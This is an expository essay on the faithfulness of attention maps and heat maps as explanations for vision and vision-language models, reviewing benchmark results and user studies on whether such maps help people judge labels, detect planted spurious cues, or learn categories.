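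### The debate about attention in text

Researchers first disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction in work on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and then average over the words with attention. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace could often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same output.

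This can happen with the three locations above. Weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7 also give a score of 0.3 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The third location is now the brightest, and the second, which had contributed most, gets no weight. If two maps this different give the same score, it is hard to see why either should count as the explanation.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network the same. The network would never have produced those weights. A real alternative would be a trained network that makes the same predictions but produces different weights for every text, so they tried to train such networks. They then gave both kinds of weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights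 helped this model more, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

They also found that on some of the data sets, a network that weighted all words equally did about as well. Attention can't explain much there, because the network hardly needs it. They disputed the idea that an explanation has to be the only possible one. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible account of it or the one true account.

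Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection seems logically right to me, but it doesn't solve the problem with contributions. Even if the network would never produce weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7, its actual weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 may still be a poor guide to what each location added.

The arithmetic also applies to images, since a vision network with attention computes a weighted average of vectors too. The measurements don't carry over, because the recurrent networks had a single layer of attention, while a vision transformer has many sets of weights in every layer. Jeanneret and colleagues' own comparison on HiT is better evidence about images than Jain and Wallace's paper, which they cite among studies that argue against attention maps.

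Akula and Zhu's *Attention cannot be an Explanation* doesn't settle this debate, despite its title. They tested other heat maps instead of attention weights, assumed that attention is faithful for image classification, and asked only whether it improves people's trust. A faithful map could fail to improve trust if people found it hard to interpret, and trust could increase even if the map were unfaithful.

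### Attention and other methods on the same network

Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark includes attention rollout on only one of its eight networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, because the other seven lack the class token that rollout needs. The table compares rollout with five other methods on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention layers, much as Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method does. The faithfulness estimate measures how well the importance of the masked pixels agrees with the change in the output. The last column shows how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

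| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention rollout | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.090 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.939 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.051 | 1.677 |
| single-patch occlusion | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.995 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.186 |

A different method scored best in each column. Rollout was the most stable of all 13 methods, but it had the lowest faithfulness estimate and was barely better than a random pixel in the pointing game. Its stability is unimpressive because its maps were nearly flat, and a map that was the same for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

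RISE and occlusion had the two highest faithfulness estimates, as one would expect, since both methods work by masking and the estimate is itself a masking test. LIME also works by masking but did poorly. The estimate is not very dependable, though. Across the eight networks, its differences between methods fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

A second masking score, faithfulness correlation, didn't distinguish between the methods. For each photograph, the program masked 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the importance of each set with the change in the output. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.23 across photographs. Twenty pairs of unrelated numbers would give the same spread, so the scores for single photographs were probably almost pure noise. Each set covered less than half a percent of the image, which may have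 been too little to change the output much.

The rankings also depended on the network. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 in the pointing game on a ResNet-50 and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged only 0.35, so a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

The wafer researchers compared rollout with RISE on one small design, ViT-Tiny, which they trained separately for wafers and for products.

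| Test | Rollout | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| wafers, deletion (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.093 |
| wafers, insertion (higher is better) | 0.689 | 0.818 |
| products, deletion (lower is better) | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| products, insertion (higher is better) | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| products, overlap with the defect (higher is better) | 0.244 | 0.116 |

RISE scored best on both wafer tests, but rollout scored best on two of the three product tests. Rollout's maps overlapped with the defects more than those of any other method on any of the four networks, yet they had a poor deletion score. If the network classifies a black area as a defect, covering the real defect won't change the label, even if the map located it accurately. The product results come from 200 images and a single training run per network, so they may not hold for other networks. Rollout needs only one run of the network per image, compared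 with 4,000 for RISE.

As in Chefer and colleagues' tests, rollout usually does worse than methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masks the 196 patches of an image one by one, in both orders, and subtracts one area from the other. With the same fill, this equals insertion minus deletion, so map A in the first example would score 0.675 − 0.30 = 0.375. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, relevance propagation 0.340, AGCAM (which combines gradients with attention) 0.369, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.382. The gap between rollout and BiCAM was much wider on a two-class test with photographs from another collection, VOC, where rollout scored 0.148 and BiCAM 0.463.

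Adding gradients to rollout may not be enough to identify the patches the model used. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Grad-CAM scored better than a version of rollout with gradients on both insertion and deletion tests, across four transformers and two sets of medical images.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on vision-language models, using maps of where people looked as well as maps from the model. The human maps did better than raw attention and rollout in every comparison. In one, the deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.589 for the human maps, 0.723 for raw attention and 0.901 for rollout. People know where in the image the answer is, and the model apparently depended on roughly the same regions.

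### The right region and the wrong answer

Even when attention falls on the right region, the answer may be wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, using vision-language models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. For questions where people had marked the image region containing the answer, they compared the attention on image tokens inside and outside that region. The early layers attended mostly to the question text. In the deeper layers, the marked region received far more attention per token than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly.

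Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often detect the evidence but don't use it. In one example, a model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", which they attribute to the two terms often appearing together in training text.

"Seeing" may be too strong a word, though, because a high attention weight shows only that a vector had a large share in an average. The vector may have added nothing towards the right answer, as with the first of the three locations above. The model may also have used the region but misread it. Most of the questions required reading text in documents, receipts and photographs, so the model could, for example, have read an 8 as a 3.

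To help the models use the evidence, Liu and colleagues gave them an altered image in which the regions with little attention were darker. They first used about 100 examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention agreed best with the marked regions. They averaged the attention of these layers, smoothed the result into a mask e between 0 and 1, and multiplied the brightness of each pixel by

α + (1 − α) × e

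With α = 0.5, a pixel with no attention keeps half its brightness. The choice of layers made a large difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a token inside the marked region had more attention than one outside it in 68.5% of comparisons with all layers averaged, and in 85.2% with their method. But layers chosen because their attention matches people's judgments aren't necessarily the ones that determined the answer.

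The altered images raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence changed that share by less than one point. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions contained useful information that the models had not fully used.

Liu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about each model's own attention. For technical reasons, they used a Qwen model's attention to highlight images for the LLaVA and InternVL models, which were four of the eight models. The largest improvement, 11.1 points for the smaller LLaVA model, came from another model's attention map. The four models that may have used their own attention improved by 4.6 to 6.5 points. Some of the gain could also come from darkening distracting text elsewhere in the image.

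Neither the attention maps nor the altered images show what a wrong answer was based on. Covering the marked region and asking the question again would help show whether the model relied on it. If the model still gives the same wrong answer, it probably didn't base that answer on the region.

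## Whether the highlighted patches help people

Darkening the less attended parts of an image helped Liu and colleagues' models, but most heat maps are meant for people. People might use them to judge whether a label is right, find a fault in a model, or learn to recognize the classes.

Some studies test none of these uses. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people compared four heat maps of each photograph and chose the clearest and most accurate. They could judge clarity but not accuracy, because they could not know which pixels the network had used.

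### Judging whether a label is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 19 online studies with 50 people each. Participants saw a photograph and an explanation but not the names of the classes, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds. In one task, they saw the explanation for a single prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds.

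| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct class when the model was right | Picked it when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. If someone finds its Grad-CAM map convincing, the probability that the label is right is

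0.8 × 0.724 / (0.8 × 0.724 + 0.2 × 0.672) = 0.81

A convincing map should therefore raise the reader's confidence by only about one percentage point. With ProtoPNet, the probability would rise to 0.85.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. But they had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may simply tend to accept what a computer tells them. The results show that explanations didn't stop people from believing wrong predictions, but they don't show that explanations caused the belief.

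Kim and colleagues showed people Grad-CAM maps for different classes. When the network was wrong, people picked the correct class hardly more often than by guessing, but when asked which class the network had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. They may have chosen the class whose map looked most convincing, which was often the class the network had wrongly predicted.

The BagNet results are more surprising because the task was simpler. A BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to know its prediction. Exact contributions are of little use to people who can't see the difference between two maps, and participants found the reddest one 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

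Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations, partly because people in pilot studies found a full ProtoTree overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the simplified version hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. The full version might have given better results, but only if people could follow it. The simplification matters less for another finding, that people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues had already demonstrated this mismatch, and the correlation shows its size.

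People valued the explanations anyway. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Heat maps or similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without explanations. The 320 participants saw photographs, each with a ResNet-34's label and confidence and a few examples of the class, and decided whether each label was right. Because everyone saw the label, explanations couldn't help by revealing it, as they could in PJ-X's guessing test. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third contained faint noise designed to fool it.

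| What participants saw in addition | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| heat map from a learned mask | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| heat map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The maps of the most prominent object came from a separate network with no access to the classifier, so they can't explain its predictions. People still did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. Any help heat maps give in this task may come from pointing at the object rather than from showing what the classifier used.

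Similar photographs helped most on ImageNet. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, the photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. Heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. With dogs, the similar photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and accuracy fell. The advantage on ImageNet may not be dependable, because in the later correspondence study, people who saw similar photographs alone did worse on ImageNet than people with no explanation.

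Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, far more than normal, so Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighting each kind by how often it occurs. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence 84.8%, and the best heat-map group 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time and people with similar photographs 82.9%, but those with heat maps or only the confidence did worse than the rule. Similar photographs went from harmful to helpful for dogs, probably because they led people to accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right.

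The researchers also tested whether automatic scores predict which maps help people. They used three measures of how well a map locates the object, including the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these measures and people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. In the other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship.

These correlations are weaker evidence against the automatic scores than they seem. On average, only about two people judged each photograph with a given explanation, so the accuracy for a single photograph depended largely on chance, which pulls the correlations towards zero. All the photographs in this analysis had correct labels, so the correlations can't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch mistakes. They also concern scores for locating the object, not the masking tests of faithfulness.

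### Clinicians and wrong diagnoses

Neither study involved people who judge images for a living. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had only ten clinicians. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly and improved decisions in 23 of 34.

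The figure for decisions is partly misleading, because some studies compare explained predictions with no AI at all. One of the 23 had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a network's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the heat map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study, in a working emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

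Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one, which used ProtoPNet, had mixed results. The ProtoPNet explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for online participants. The review also found that explanations based on examples were more consistently associated with better decisions than heat maps were, similar to Nguyen and colleagues' results for ImageNet. About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, so both comparisons are uncertain.

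Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested the heat map separately from the network's diagnosis. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for injuries and other pathology in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants answered first from the X-ray alone, then after seeing a heat map, and then after seeing the network's diagnosis and confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed with the heat map, from 52.2% to 52.8%. On X-rays that did show pathology, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% with the heat map, then rose to 72.4% with the diagnosis.

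One possible reason is that the network produced heat maps for normal X-rays too, so participants had to guess whether a bright area meant the network had found something there. Students said the map had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants used their phones, so the numbers may not apply to a good system in a hospital.

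Clinicians can also trust a wrong label even when nothing is highlighted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggested category was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. A study of heat maps therefore needs a group that sees only the label, or researchers may attribute trust to the map when the label produced it.

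Measured over-reliance also depends on the reference diagnoses. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) counted 354 cases of over-reliance when ambiguous images were treated as negative and 533 when the same images were treated as positive. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a recent review, recommends recording clinicians' decisions before and after they see the model's output. Researchers can then count changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

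### Finding a planted fault

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and researchers often cite this as an example of finding a classifier's fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find such a fault without knowing what to look for. They added an artificial cue, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

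The study's 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew about the possible cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
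|---|---|---|---|---|
| predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| the most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model when they hadn't been warned. When they had, only the concept scores did, and these require someone to choose the right concept to test. This conclusion may slightly understate how much the heat maps helped, since the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one. People apparently had some doubts, but a neutral rating wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

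Part of the difficulty comes from the heat maps themselves. A map can reveal that a network relies on a hospital tag only if the X-ray contains the tag and the map is for the class that the tag indicates. Even then, the gradient-based maps often highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. When the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinctive object to highlight, none of the maps revealed it reliably.

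In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants judged dog-breed classifiers with several kinds of planted fault, including backgrounds that gave away the breed. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people detected most of the faults from the predicted labels rather than from the explanations, but the background fault was an exception. A classifier trained on scrambled labels makes obvious mistakes, while one that relies on backgrounds can still predict the correct breed.

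More elaborate explanations don't necessarily help people more. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial images with known biases. People found it hard to interpret automatically discovered concepts, and images altered to change the prediction were not significantly better than a simple display based on the model's outputs. *Two4Two* (2021), a pilot with the same kind of images, used a grid of examples in which each column covered a range of scores. Such a grid takes almost no effort to make, so new methods should have to outperform it.

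A misleading map can be worse than none. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied five examples from a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, then predicted its output for seven new photographs. Those given maps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier, predicted less accurately than those given no maps. Similar maps did no harm in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but participants there judged whether the label was right, which they could do by looking at the animal, while participants in the 2021 study needed to know about the classifier's bias to predict its output.

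Newer work lets people act on what they find. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked PIP-Net prototypes they considered spurious. Each prototype stands for patches from many images, so the students didn't need to come across the one photograph that revealed the problem. But there were only six sessions, and the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, so the experiment doesn't overturn Adebayo and colleagues' finding about people who have no warning.

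### Learning to recognize the classes

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) tested whether highlighted regions help people learn to identify butterflies, signs of disease in retinal scans, and Chinese characters. Online learners saw 20 images, guessed the class of each, and received the correct answer. Some also saw a heat map for the correct class, which alternated with the image every half second. The learners then classified 20 new images without feedback. About 40 people took part in each condition.

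The researchers also varied the choice of teaching images. An existing algorithm, STRICT, represents a learner as someone who holds a rule h and may switch to another when it gives a wrong answer. Whenever a rule misclassifies an image x, the algorithm multiplies the rule's probability by

1 / (1 + exp(−α y h(x)))

where y is 1 or −1 for the true class, h(x) is the rule's score, and α determines how consistently the learner follows the rule. With α = 0.5, a rule that gives a score of 2 to an image whose true class is −1 keeps only 27% of its weight. STRICT chooses the images that should reduce the learner's expected error most.

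Mac Aodha and colleagues' own algorithm, EXPLAIN, also favours typical images and heat maps that are easy to read. It measures the difficulty of a map as

−(1/J) Σ_j e_j log e_j

where e_j is the brightness of pixel j, from 0 to 1, and J is the number of pixels. Fully bright or dark pixels add nothing to the sum, while a pixel of brightness 0.5 adds about 0.35. A small, sharp highlight therefore counts as easier than a diffuse glow.

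| Teaching images and feedback | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| random, answer only | 65.20% | 51.05% | 47.05% |
| random, answer and heat map | 67.31% | 62.58% | 58.90% |
| chosen by STRICT, answer only | 65.00% | 64.63% | 51.91% |
| chosen by EXPLAIN, answer and heat map | 68.33% | 72.38% | 46.35% |

The first two rows show the effect of the heat maps most clearly, because both groups learned from random images. The maps improved scores by more than two questions out of 20 for retinal scans and Chinese characters, but by less than half a question for butterflies. Retinal scans are well aligned and have no confusing backgrounds, which made good heat maps easier to produce.

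EXPLAIN did worst on Chinese characters. The fourth image it chose was an unusual version of the character in the third, and most learners got it wrong, so a clear highlight evidently doesn't make up for a badly chosen example. After the researchers replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on people's judgments and rated the maps by hand, EXPLAIN reached 65.44%, compared with 53.06% for STRICT with the new similarities.

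No group saw highlights in irrelevant places, so the flashing overlay may have caused some of the improvement by making people look more carefully. The tests also came straight after the lessons, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted. Still, the gains are in the same direction as those in the patch-swap experiments, and larger for two of the three subjects.

### Why a convincing patch can mislead

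A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but the reader has to work out what the network responded to there. If the map highlights a red-winged blackbird's shoulder, most people will think of its colour, even if the network responded to compression traces like those in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Red shoulders are good evidence for the species, so the prediction seems better supported, but that support comes from the reader's own knowledge.

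The same thing can happen when the label is wrong. If a network labels a husky "wolf" and the map highlights its head, a reader can easily find something wolf-like about the ears and muzzle. The map for "husky" would probably look much the same, but the reader doesn't see it. Showing both maps could help if they look different. Of the two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that reduced over-reliance, one used contrasting explanations and the other added friction to make clinicians think before accepting a prediction.

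Readers can also distrust a sound network. If a map highlights a hospital tag, they may reject the network because the tag looks like the kind of shortcut they have heard about.

### When a justification is enough

A highlighted patch can help people learn even if the model didn't use it. Mac Aodha and colleagues' learners had to recognize a disease rather than predict a network's output, so a highlight that marked the disease would have taught them equally well if the network had relied on something else.

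A justification can also help people judge a label if they can check the justification themselves. Anyone can see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's colours, which counts against the label "lorikeet" however the network arrived at it. Checking is much harder with two similar dog breeds, because most people don't know which differences matter. Experts might do better, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show that experts don't always check.

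The reply fails when the goal is to find faults in the network. The more convincingly a red-winged blackbird's shoulder justifies the prediction, the less reason people have to ask whether the network relied on the cattails in the background.
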